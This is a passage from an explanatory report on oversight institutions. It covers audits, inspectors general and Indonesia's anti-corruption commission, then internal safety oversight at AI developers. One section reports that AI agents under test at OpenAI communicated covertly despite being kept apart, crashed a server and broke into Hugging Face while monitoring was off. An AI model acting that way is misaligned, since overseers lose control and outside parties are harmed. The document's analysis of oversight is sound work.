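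Insiders can also weaken scrutiny over time. Zamboni and Litschig describe a programme in India in which a charity recorded whether nurses came to work. Absences fell at first, but within eighteen months the programme had no effect because its administrators had undermined it.

### What officials do to avoid trouble

Officials can respond to an audit by changing how they take advantage of their position. The auditors in Java checked receipts and roads but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had someone in a paid job on the project. Olken could not prove that the extra hiring of relatives was favouritism, since a project head worried about quality might hire people he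 trusts. But favouritism seems more likely, because workers with many other social ties gained no similar advantage from the audits.

Audits also change how honest officials behave, and this can do more harm than the theft. An official who runs a complicated tender may make a mistake that looks like fraud, and he can avoid that risk by buying nothing. Guilherme Lichand and two co-authors studied Brazilian health spending after the lottery began. According to Avis and colleagues' summary of the study, corruption in health fell by 5.4% in places next to an audited town. But Lichand and his co-authors also found that municipalities cut useful health spending. The study compares how different groups of towns changed over time, so the result is reliable only if those groups were on similar paths before the audits. If the finding is right, the programme would look like a success in a study that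 counted only corrupt acts, even though patients were worse off.

Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2019), in *Can Audits Backfire?*, found a different distortion in Chile, where audited public bodies went on to hold fewer open auctions and buy more through direct contracts with a supplier of their choice. The national comptroller gave each body a score that helped decide whether to audit it. Bodies just above and just below the score's cut-off were nearly identical, so any later difference between them probably came from the audits.

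An auction involves more rules than a direct contract, so auditors had more to check and found more mistakes. This gave officials who wanted a clean report a reason to avoid auctions, even though auctions exist partly to prevent favouritism. Gerardino and colleagues studied bodies close to the cut-off, so the effect on much riskier or safer ones may differ. Direct contracts are also not always worse, since an auction for a small, urgent repair can waste time.

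In Brazil, the threat of an audit reduced corruption most where officials had restricted competition, but in Chile, audits encouraged officials to restrict competition. An audit office could reduce this effect fairly cheaply by making officials justify each decision not to hold an auction, and by judging a purchase on how serious its faults are rather than how many it has.

### The savings that watchdogs report

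American IGs as a group and GAO each report tens of billions of dollars in savings in a typical year. They often divide their total by their budget to show a large return on every dollar. The IGs' figures use terms defined in the Inspector General Act.

| Term | What counts | Why the money may never appear |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned cost | Spending that an audit says broke a rule, lacked adequate documents, or was unnecessary or unreasonable | Managers may disagree, or the missing documents may turn up |
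| Disallowed cost | A questioned cost that managers agree the government should not bear | The agency still has to get the money back |
| Funds put to better use | Money the agency could use more efficiently by following a recommendation, such as cancelling an order | The agency may ignore the advice, or spend the money on something else |

Suppose an IG audits the purchase of a hundred ambulances and reports €1.3 million in "questioned costs", made up of a €1 million overpayment and €300,000 of fuel with missing receipts. The fuel receipts then turn up. Managers agree that the supplier overcharged, but it has gone bankrupt and repays only €100,000. If the IG also advises against buying twenty more ambulances at €50,000 each, the report adds €1 million in "funds put to better use". The department may well take the advice but still spend the €1 million, for example on a new garage.

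The figures are useful for checking whether managers act on audits, especially when an office reports separately the amounts it questioned, the amounts managers accepted and the amounts the agency recovered. GAO is stricter than this example suggests, because it counts a financial benefit only after an agency or Congress has acted on its work. But it still has to judge how much of the change was due to that work, since Congress may cancel a weapon because of a combination of a GAO report, a failed test and a tight budget.

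None of these totals compares what happened with what would have happened without the audit. They also leave out deterrence, which produced most of the benefit in Java. A total of questioned costs would include spending for which a village had lost the receipts, but not the fraud that fear of the auditors had prevented. Similarly, the fall in IG reports in 2026 will probably reduce the savings that IGs claim, but the lower figure will not show how much extra fraud resulted.

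An office could measure the effect of its audits by choosing some routine ones at random. An IG whose department funds 400 similar clinics could pick 100 at random, warn them of an audit, and later check a sample of all 400 in the same way. Most of the staff could keep working on complaints and known risks, so anyone already under suspicion could still be investigated.

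## Reputation and outside supporters as protection

If enough people outside the body it oversees value a watchdog, politicians who attack it may lose votes or allies. These supporters, its outside constituency, can sometimes protect it when its legal safeguards fail. American inspectors general publish the savings from their work partly to persuade Congress and taxpayers that their offices are worth keeping.

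### How agencies gain autonomy

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gave the best-known account of this protection in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He asked why, in the early twentieth century, the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture got Congress to adopt policies they had designed themselves, while the Interior Department did not. He found that middle-level officials at the two successful departments had built a reputation, among groups with little else in common, for doing something useful that nobody else could do. The Post Office, for example, won over farmers by delivering mail to their homes and moral reformers by seizing obscene publications, so a congressman who wanted to block it had to offend both groups.

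The variety of supporters matters as much as their number. If they all vote for one party, the other party loses little by attacking the agency.

Watchdogs find it harder to win support than the Post Office did, because farmers noticed when the mail came but taxpayers don't notice a fraud that an audit prevented. An official whose contract the auditor questioned, meanwhile, may resent it for years. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) helps to explain how such an office can still gain support. It defines reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by several audiences at once, and separates a reputation for results from reputations for technical skill, moral purpose and fair procedure. An auditor whose every report annoys a ministry can therefore still be known for accuracy, even inside that ministry.

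A watchdog can also benefit from the government's unpopularity. Xu and Xu (2023), in *Differential public support and the independence of anti-corruption agencies*, studied Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, using its enforcement records from 1974 to 2019 and opinion surveys from 1992 to 2019. The commission was most responsive to public complaints when people thought other branches of government lacked integrity. People who distrusted the government were also more willing to let the commission work without much oversight, even if they thought it abused its power. This support is useful protection for a watchdog, but distrust of government is not a healthy basis for it. The surveys measure what people say they would tolerate, so they don't prove that public support stopped anyone from interfering.

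A watchdog's supporters can include foreign donors as well as voters. Xu and Xu cite Lithuania, where an American grant that depended on the anti-corruption agency's independence helped deter parliament from tampering with the agency.

### When removal pays

A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, shows how these pressures combine. A ruler removes a watchdog when the expected harm from its findings exceeds the political cost of removal:

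*pL > nS + rB*

Here *p* is the chance that the watchdog will publish something damaging, and *L* is the loss if it does. Removing the watchdog has a chance *n* of becoming a major news story, with a loss of *S*, and a chance *r* of leading the legislature to retaliate, with a loss of *B*. Losses are in percentage points of the vote at the next election.

Suppose a president thinks there is a 30% chance that a watchdog will issue a report that loses him 5 points. If he dismisses the watchdog, he sees a 50% chance that the dismissal will make headlines and lose him 2 points, and a 10% chance that legislators will retaliate and lose him another 2.

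| Situation | Expected harm | Cost of removal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | 50% × 2 + 10% × 2 = 1.2 | Removed |
| A notice rule raises the chance of headlines to 80% | 1.5 | 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 | Kept |
| A divided legislature raises the chance of retaliation to 40% | 1.5 | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | Kept |
| Close media attention raises the chance of headlines to 90%, and a scandal costs 6 points | 30% × 6 = 1.8 | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 | Kept |
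| A respected record raises the cost of headlines to 3.5 points, and a scandal costs 6 | 1.8 | 1.75 + 0.2 = 1.95 | Kept |
| The same respected watchdog now has strong evidence, so *p* is 60% | 60% × 6 = 3.6 | 1.95 | Removed |

Media attention and a good reputation give a government more reason to leave a watchdog alone but also more reason to silence it, because the people who would object to losing a trusted watchdog also believe what it publishes. A watchdog is therefore in most danger when it is both credible and close to proving something serious.

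The rule leaves out quieter methods, such as cutting the watchdog's budget or amending its statute. It also treats the ruler as one person. If all the main parties attack a watchdog together, angry voters have nobody to switch to and *S* falls for everyone.

### How the public defended Indonesia's KPK

Indonesia passed a law in 2002 creating the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) to pursue corruption that had become routine under President Suharto. The KPK could tap phones, obtain bank records and prosecute its own cases. It jailed a central bank governor, a speaker of parliament and a chief justice of the Constitutional Court. By 2019 it had lost only one of more than 500 prosecutions, according to Indonesia at Melbourne's *Amendments spell disaster for the KPK*. But it borrowed many of its investigators from the police, whose senior officers it sometimes had to investigate.

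*Testing the Limits of Public Integrity* (Umam and Head, 2020) describes the confrontation that followed. In 2009 a KPK wiretap picked up Susno Duadji, the chief of police detectives, allegedly seeking a bribe to help a rich depositor withdraw money from a failing bank. News of the wiretap leaked, and Susno asked how a gecko dared to challenge a crocodile. The police then accused two KPK commissioners of taking bribes and arrested them in October. The KPK's own law required commissioners to step aside if they became criminal suspects, so the police could disable its leadership before proving anything.

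Evidence aired at the Constitutional Court suggested that the police had fabricated the case. Thousands of people marched in Jakarta and other cities, and almost all the main media supported the KPK. President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono set up an inquiry. The Hindu reported that it cleared both commissioners. Yudhoyono had the charges dropped, but the KPK still suffered, as many investigators returned to the police and several cases against powerful people stalled.

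In 2012 Indonesia's parliament held up money for a new headquarters for the KPK, the country's anti-corruption commission, and the public donated towards the building. That October, police officers came to the KPK's offices to arrest Novel Baswedan, who was investigating a police general, and a crowd gathered to protect him. President Yudhoyono told the police to leave the general's case to the KPK, and in 2013 a court sentenced the general to ten years in prison. Malay Mail (2013) judged that gutting the commission "would almost certainly cost votes".

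Public support for the KPK was "comparatively tepid" in 2015, according to Indonesia at Melbourne's *Corruption eradication in 2016*. Media owners had taken sides in the 2014 election, and some leading activists had since joined the circle of the new president, Joko Widodo. In January 2015, the KPK named Budi Gunawan, Widodo's choice for police chief, as a corruption suspect, and the police again pursued the commissioners. Widodo dropped the nomination, but a court ruled the KPK's investigation invalid, the KPK gave up the case, and Gunawan became deputy police chief. Even so, two attempts in parliament to rewrite the KPK's law failed.

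### Why the 2019 law passed

On 17 September 2019 parliament amended the KPK's law, less than two weeks after taking up the bill. The amendment placed the KPK within the executive branch and made its staff civil servants. It also created a supervisory board, appointed by the president, which had to approve wiretaps, searches and seizures. According to *Political Revenge?* (Price 2024), parliament said it wanted to protect human rights and shift the KPK towards prevention. An agency with such powers needs some check on its wiretaps, but a judge could have provided one without giving the president a say.

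Large student protests followed on 24 September (RSIS, 2019). Widodo declined to sign the law but didn't revoke it, and it took effect automatically in October.

The protests came a week too late to stop the 2019 bill. The students also opposed a new criminal code, but parliament had not yet voted on that and postponed it. According to The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi weakens civil society, Prabowo should reverse course* (2024), nationwide rallies in August 2024 made legislators abandon a bill on regional elections before they had passed it. Stopping a vote seems much easier than reversing one, so parliament's speed in passing the 2019 bill probably mattered a great deal.

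The attackers were also different. In 2009 the police had attacked the KPK, and Yudhoyono could win credit by restraining them. In 2019 the governing parties and the opposition acted together, with the president's consent, so voters could not easily punish one party by choosing another. Legislators also had strong reasons of their own to attack the KPK, which was pursuing or had pursued about two dozen members of that parliament. Under the rule, they had more to fear from the KPK's findings and less from voters.

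Widodo had just won his second and last term, but that does not explain well why he ignored the protests, because Yudhoyono was in the same position in 2009. The split among activists and media owners is a better explanation, although it was already visible in 2015, when the attempts to change the law failed. Four episodes are too few to show how much each difference contributed. *The limits of civil society activism in Indonesia* (Mudhoffir, 2022) criticizes middle-class reformers more broadly for concentrating on designing new institutions and leaving the existing distribution of power alone.

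### The KPK since 2019

The KPK's best-known method was the sting operation, in which its agents caught officials taking a bribe. It carried out 30 in 2018, 21 in 2019, seven in 2020 and six in 2021, according to Indonesia Business Post. Between 2019 and 2020, its preliminary inquiries fell from 142 to 111 and its full investigations fell from 145 to 91, according to The Jakarta Post's *2021 a make or break year for KPK in restoring trust* (2021).

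The pandemic probably explains part of the fall in 2020, but stings had already declined in 2019. The new approval rules also explain only part of it. In May 2021 the Constitutional Court ended the requirement to get the supervisory board's permission, but the number of stings did not recover that year. By then the KPK had new leaders, and 75 employees had failed a civil service test written specially for the agency. Most of them, including Novel, lost their jobs.

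The KPK still arrested two serving ministers in late 2020, and both went to prison. But a 2023 assessment, summarised in Indoleft's *KPK's independence, integrity and performance plummet after 2019 KPK Law revisions* (2023), found a clear decline in all three. The same year, police named the KPK's chairman, Firli Bahuri, as a suspect in the extortion of a minister his agency was investigating, though he denied the allegation. The KPK also faced accusations that it was choosing cases to influence the 2024 election. All this gave the public less reason to march in the agency's defence, so any further attack on it would carry less political risk.

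### What seeking public favour does to the work

A watchdog that depends on public support may start choosing cases for their popularity. A governor caught with a suitcase of cash attracts more attention than a badly designed licensing system, even if the licensing system costs the public more. In 2012, when support for the KPK was at its height, Bertrand de Speville, a former head of Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, complained in *Discourse* that the KPK seemed to be choosing what not to investigate. Its near-perfect conviction rate may partly reflect such choices. Before 2019, the KPK could not drop a case after formally opening it, which gave it a reason to open only cases it was sure to win.

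American IGs face a less visible version of this problem. In *Monitoring Government* (1993), the political scientist Paul Light distinguishes three ways of making agencies accountable: enforcing rules, rewarding good results, and giving agencies the staff and systems they need to do the work. He criticises IGs for concentrating on the first. Broken rules are quick to find and easy to count, and members of Congress can announce the savings at once. Rebuilding an agency's computer system, by contrast, costs money now and may not bring benefits until someone else is in office.

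Scandal also made IGs better known than years of routine reports had. According to Light, the public knew little about them until 1989, when news broke that officials at the Department of Housing and Urban Development had steered subsidies to people with political connections. IGs were front-page news within days. An office that learns from this will look for the next scandal and may neglect the less newsworthy weaknesses that allow scandals to happen.

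Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity* similarly argues that current oversight focuses too heavily on process and failure, which discourages agencies from taking sensible risks. The Chilean officials who avoided auctions after an audit largely fit this description.

Light's criticism is fair, but he gives too little weight to two advantages of compliance work. Checking receipts can be very useful, since audits in Java and Brazil reduced theft mainly where officials left a paper trail. Compliance findings are also easier to defend, because an IG who reports a missing invoice can show the file. Calling a programme badly designed invites the reply that elected politicians should decide. If IGs moved entirely to broader questions, they could lose the reputation for neutrality that protects them.

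A better remedy would be to change what IGs get credit for. Federal News Network's *Focus on how a 'good' inspector general performs* (2026) proposes judging IGs by concrete performance factors. That would help if the factors included whether an agency fixed the cause of a problem, but counting reports and dollars again would reward the habits Light criticises.

### Why Congress did little in 2025

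Congress did very little in response when Trump ignored the notice rule in January 2025. The letter from Grassley and Durbin led to no formal action by either house. Republican senator Lindsey Graham said that Trump should follow the law next time, but that he was not very worried about the change of personnel. Trump later dismissed at least four more IGs, by Pasternak's count.

Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reports that Congress rejected cuts to IGs' budgets and that members of both parties objected that autumn to the administration's moves against IGs. There are several explanations for why members did so little about the dismissals themselves, some better supported than others.

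| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Partisanship | Republicans led both houses and took no formal action, while Democratic senators supported the IGs in court | Some Republicans did defend the council's money |
| Low public knowledge | Light's account of the years before 1989 | It is old, and Congress protested in 1981, when IGs were even newer |
| Weak ties to members | Light found members divided over whether IGs had too much autonomy or too little | Nobody has measured whether members with closer ties resisted more |
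| Little to gain | Trump could have sent a proper letter and dismissed the IGs a month later | Reagan also had the power to dismiss IGs, but protests led him to rehire some |

Partisanship is the best-supported explanation for Republicans' silence in 2025. In 1981 Democrats controlled the House, and members of Reagan's own party joined the protest. In 2009 Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator who had sponsored the notice rule, criticised Obama for failing to follow it. By 2025 a Republican who defended the IGs had to confront a president with great influence over the party's primaries. Few voters could name the IGs, which may have made silence less politically risky, even if it was not the main cause.

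The weak-ties explanation is largely untested, but it is plausible because an IG's report on a distant department, unlike a new post office, gives most members of Congress nothing to show their voters. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Oversight Matters* recommends consistent and open communication between IGs and Congress, which could help if IGs talk to both parties. An IG who becomes one committee chairman's favourite source gains that chairman's protection, but the other party then has a reason to want the IG replaced.

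The incoming Democratic majorities in both houses will probably defend IGs more actively while Trump is president. That would fit the partisan explanation, so it would be weak evidence of how much Democrats value the office. Their commitment will be easier to judge when a Democratic president wants to dismiss an IG who has found something embarrassing.

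## Internal safety oversight at AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models have set up offices, mostly since 2023, to check their own safety work. A committee at OpenAI can stop the company from releasing a product, a power no inspector general has over an agency. But the companies largely designed these offices themselves, and few laws protect the people who run them.

### The offices and their powers

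The best-documented offices are at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Office | Who appoints and removes | What it sees | Whom it tells | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company | Safety and security practices across OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Yes |
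| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Test results and planned safeguards | Company leaders | No, it recommends |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Test results, safeguards and staff reports of non-compliance | The chief executive and the board | Yes under the 2024 policy, which required the officer's approval |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | Regular briefings and the company's risk reports | The board, most of whose members it can elect | Not directly |

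The Safety Advisory Group is part of OpenAI's management. Under the company's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee can halt releases, a power that the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on in October 2025 before letting OpenAI restructure.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They cannot block a model, but they can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. In April 2026 Anthropic also let them request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. The Trust's main weakness is that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

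Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the company follows its safety policy. The first two officers were co-founders, who knew the company well but also owned part of it. Under the 2024 policy, staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer go to the board. In 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

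An officer who enforces a company's safety policy can enforce only what the company puts in it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes how the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that general promise with published safety goals and risk reports. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but an officer cannot use that statement to make managers pause, as they could with a promise.

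Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses councils of senior staff to review its safety tests. The councils can draw on a great deal of expertise, but they are part of the management they check.

### Schuett's proposal for internal auditors

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, publishes the standard version. At an AI developer, it would work roughly like this:

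1. Researchers and engineers manage the risks of the models they build.
2. Specialists in safety, security and law set rules for the builders and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

Builders and specialists answer to the chief executive, while internal auditors answer to the board, which should also choose their head and set their budget.

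Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, first posted in 2023, that AI companies should add internal auditors. For example, a safety team might spend two days testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and conclude that it could not. An auditor would review the test rather than repeat it, asking whether two days was long enough, whether the team had tested the strongest version of the model, and whether anyone had changed the pass mark after seeing the results. The auditor would then report the findings to the board, even if the chief executive disliked them.

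Schuett expected such auditors to find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. He also cautioned that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. That is hard in a field where the methods change every few months. In an earlier paper on the three lines, Schuett also noted how little evidence there is that the model works; many banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis.

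He called internal audit an obvious first step that might not be enough, which seems right. It would give directors a source of information independent of the chief executive. OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that they lacked reliable information from their chief executive.

### OpenAI's board crisis of 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company belonged to a nonprofit, whose directors had a duty to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

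Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

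Helen Toner, one of the three, explained the decision in 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI gave a different account. In March 2024, after a law firm it had hired reviewed the events, it reported that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

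The directors had all the legal power they needed, but they had no supporters outside the boardroom and no evidence they were willing to publish. The staff and the main investor backed Altman. Outside support, which usually protects a watchdog from the people it oversees, in this case protected the chief executive from the board.

### The Superalignment team and the safety committee

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was moving the team's members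 into other research groups to integrate safety work more closely.

When the Superalignment team ended, safety research at OpenAI no longer had a team of its own, with leaders who could complain publicly about a broken promise of resources. Superalignment was a research team, so OpenAI did not lose an auditor, and spreading safety researchers among the people who build models can be sensible.

That same month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

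OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee later that May, with Altman as a member. He left it in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee had previously only made recommendations, but according to Fortune (2024), it also gained the power to delay launches. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that Kolter would not join the company's board but could attend its meetings and see all its safety information.

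Kolter later testified, in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had held up other models by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised the restructuring, quotes the testimony but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee acted. The delays could have been anything from two days for a missing test to two months over a dangerous model.

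### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The committee's most serious test so far came in 2026. In May, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began communicating on an improvised message board, although the company had meant to keep them apart. One team noticed, but nobody understood what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

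The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public. The software that normally monitors the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests.

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times. The employees said the company added no further controls. A spokesman responded that OpenAI takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's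 *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

Other staff took security concerns to the board. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with these complaints, which began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The employees could already reach the right people, so they needed an investigator whom executives could not overrule rather than another hotline.

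The Safety and Security Committee might have filled that role, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. After the breach, OpenAI had the committee oversee the investigation, which may have to examine the committee's own part. In August the company slowed some of its training and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

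### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of the most powerful models with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
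- send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

The company must also share these reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. This gives employees something like an IG's second line of reporting, although that line still ends inside the company.

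The Act also bars developers from punishing safety staff who report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But these rules cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

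The report must also concern a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who knows only that nobody switched the monitors on may find it hard to show such a danger. She has a stronger case if the company's published framework promised monitoring, because breaking that promise violates the Act.

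Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework mostly covers models released to outside users, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models OpenAI uses internally. The new framework also makes outside testing optional. The group believes OpenAI can be penalized only for breaching the new framework. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work and goes beyond what the law requires.

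### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of oversight that they agreed to:

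1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

This is close to what Schuett proposed. Under a timetable the White House published in December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. By then companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

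All of this is voluntary. The accord creates no legal requirements, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force overseeing the accord also told developers to report incidents of rogue behaviour, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

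The four layers do not specify who may dismiss the head of the internal team, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. Each company will also hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, which was unreliable. Some AI developers already let outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company, on terms that go further than the accord.

SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a safety framework, report incidents and provide an anonymous reporting channel. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general support its safety committee. Most of the rest is voluntary, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and any internal audit team.

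### How far the government comparison holds

An inspector general's report goes to Congress even if the agency head objects. A company's internal auditor reports only to the board, and no legislature is entitled to read the report. For OpenAI, the two attorneys general come closest to filling the legislature's role, since they can ask whether the company has kept its promises. But they are prosecutors with many other duties and cannot hold regular hearings as a legislative committee can.

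Directors are also less separate from managers than legislators are from a ministry. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that every director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required the foundation to have a second director who was not on that board within a year. The foundation seems to have met this requirement the same month by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

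The committee has a strong veto but few people to help it decide when to use it. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. By comparison, the US Defense Department's inspector general has a staff of about 1,600 but no veto. A committee without its own staff has to rely on the company's account of a model, much as a minister relies on her procurement office's account of what it buys.

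Auditors who own shares in the AI developer they work for have a conflict of interest that few government auditors face. Suppose an auditor owns $4 million of stock, and a critical report would delay a release and cut the company's value by 5%. Writing the report would cost her $200,000. The shares also give her some reason to be careful, because they would fall if a dangerous model caused a disaster. But she cannot lose more than $4 million on them, however much the model harms others. A company could remove the conflict by paying auditors only in cash, though it might then struggle to hire people who could get shares elsewhere.

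Competition puts pressure on AI developers to avoid delays, which ministries rarely face. A developer that holds back a model for two months may lose customers and researchers to another company, whereas a ministry has no rival to lose pensioners to when an auditor holds up a pension reform. Executives can also always argue that the rival is less careful. The accord could reduce this pressure a little if all six companies apply the same controls, because each would then lose less by waiting. However, Chinese developers have not signed it, and nothing stops a signatory from dropping out.

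Company directors, however, have legal duties that politicians do not. Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the most serious risks of the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream killed three people, the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the manufacturer's directors because the board had no regular procedure for overseeing food safety. Directors of an AI developer whose board never discussed safety would be exposed to a similar lawsuit. But directors who receive reports and make a poor decision are usually not liable. These lawsuits also recover only the company's losses, not the public's.

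Investors can demand information before they invest, and securities law punishes companies that mislead them. In a leaked prospectus for a public share offering, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Those investors may ask about safety, but they also want growth.

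Employees of AI developers can leave more easily than most civil servants, and developers cannot build models without them, so they have more power over their employer than an auditor's staff have over a ministry. At OpenAI, employees used that power together only once, to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Safety researchers have mostly resigned a few at a time. Their departures sometimes draw attention to a problem, but they also leave fewer people inside who know where to look for others.

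## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access to its systems as its own staff. In November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. Evaluators who have access inside an AI developer but work for someone else are called embedded assessors. They see far more than outside testers used to, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

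Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what tests just before release miss. A model can do serious damage inside a company months earlier, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Much also depends on whether the company monitors its models and how staff respond to a warning, which nobody can learn by testing the finished model.

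### What the companies agreed to

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). He compared it to the access of supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. The pilot that followed looked much more restrictive (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

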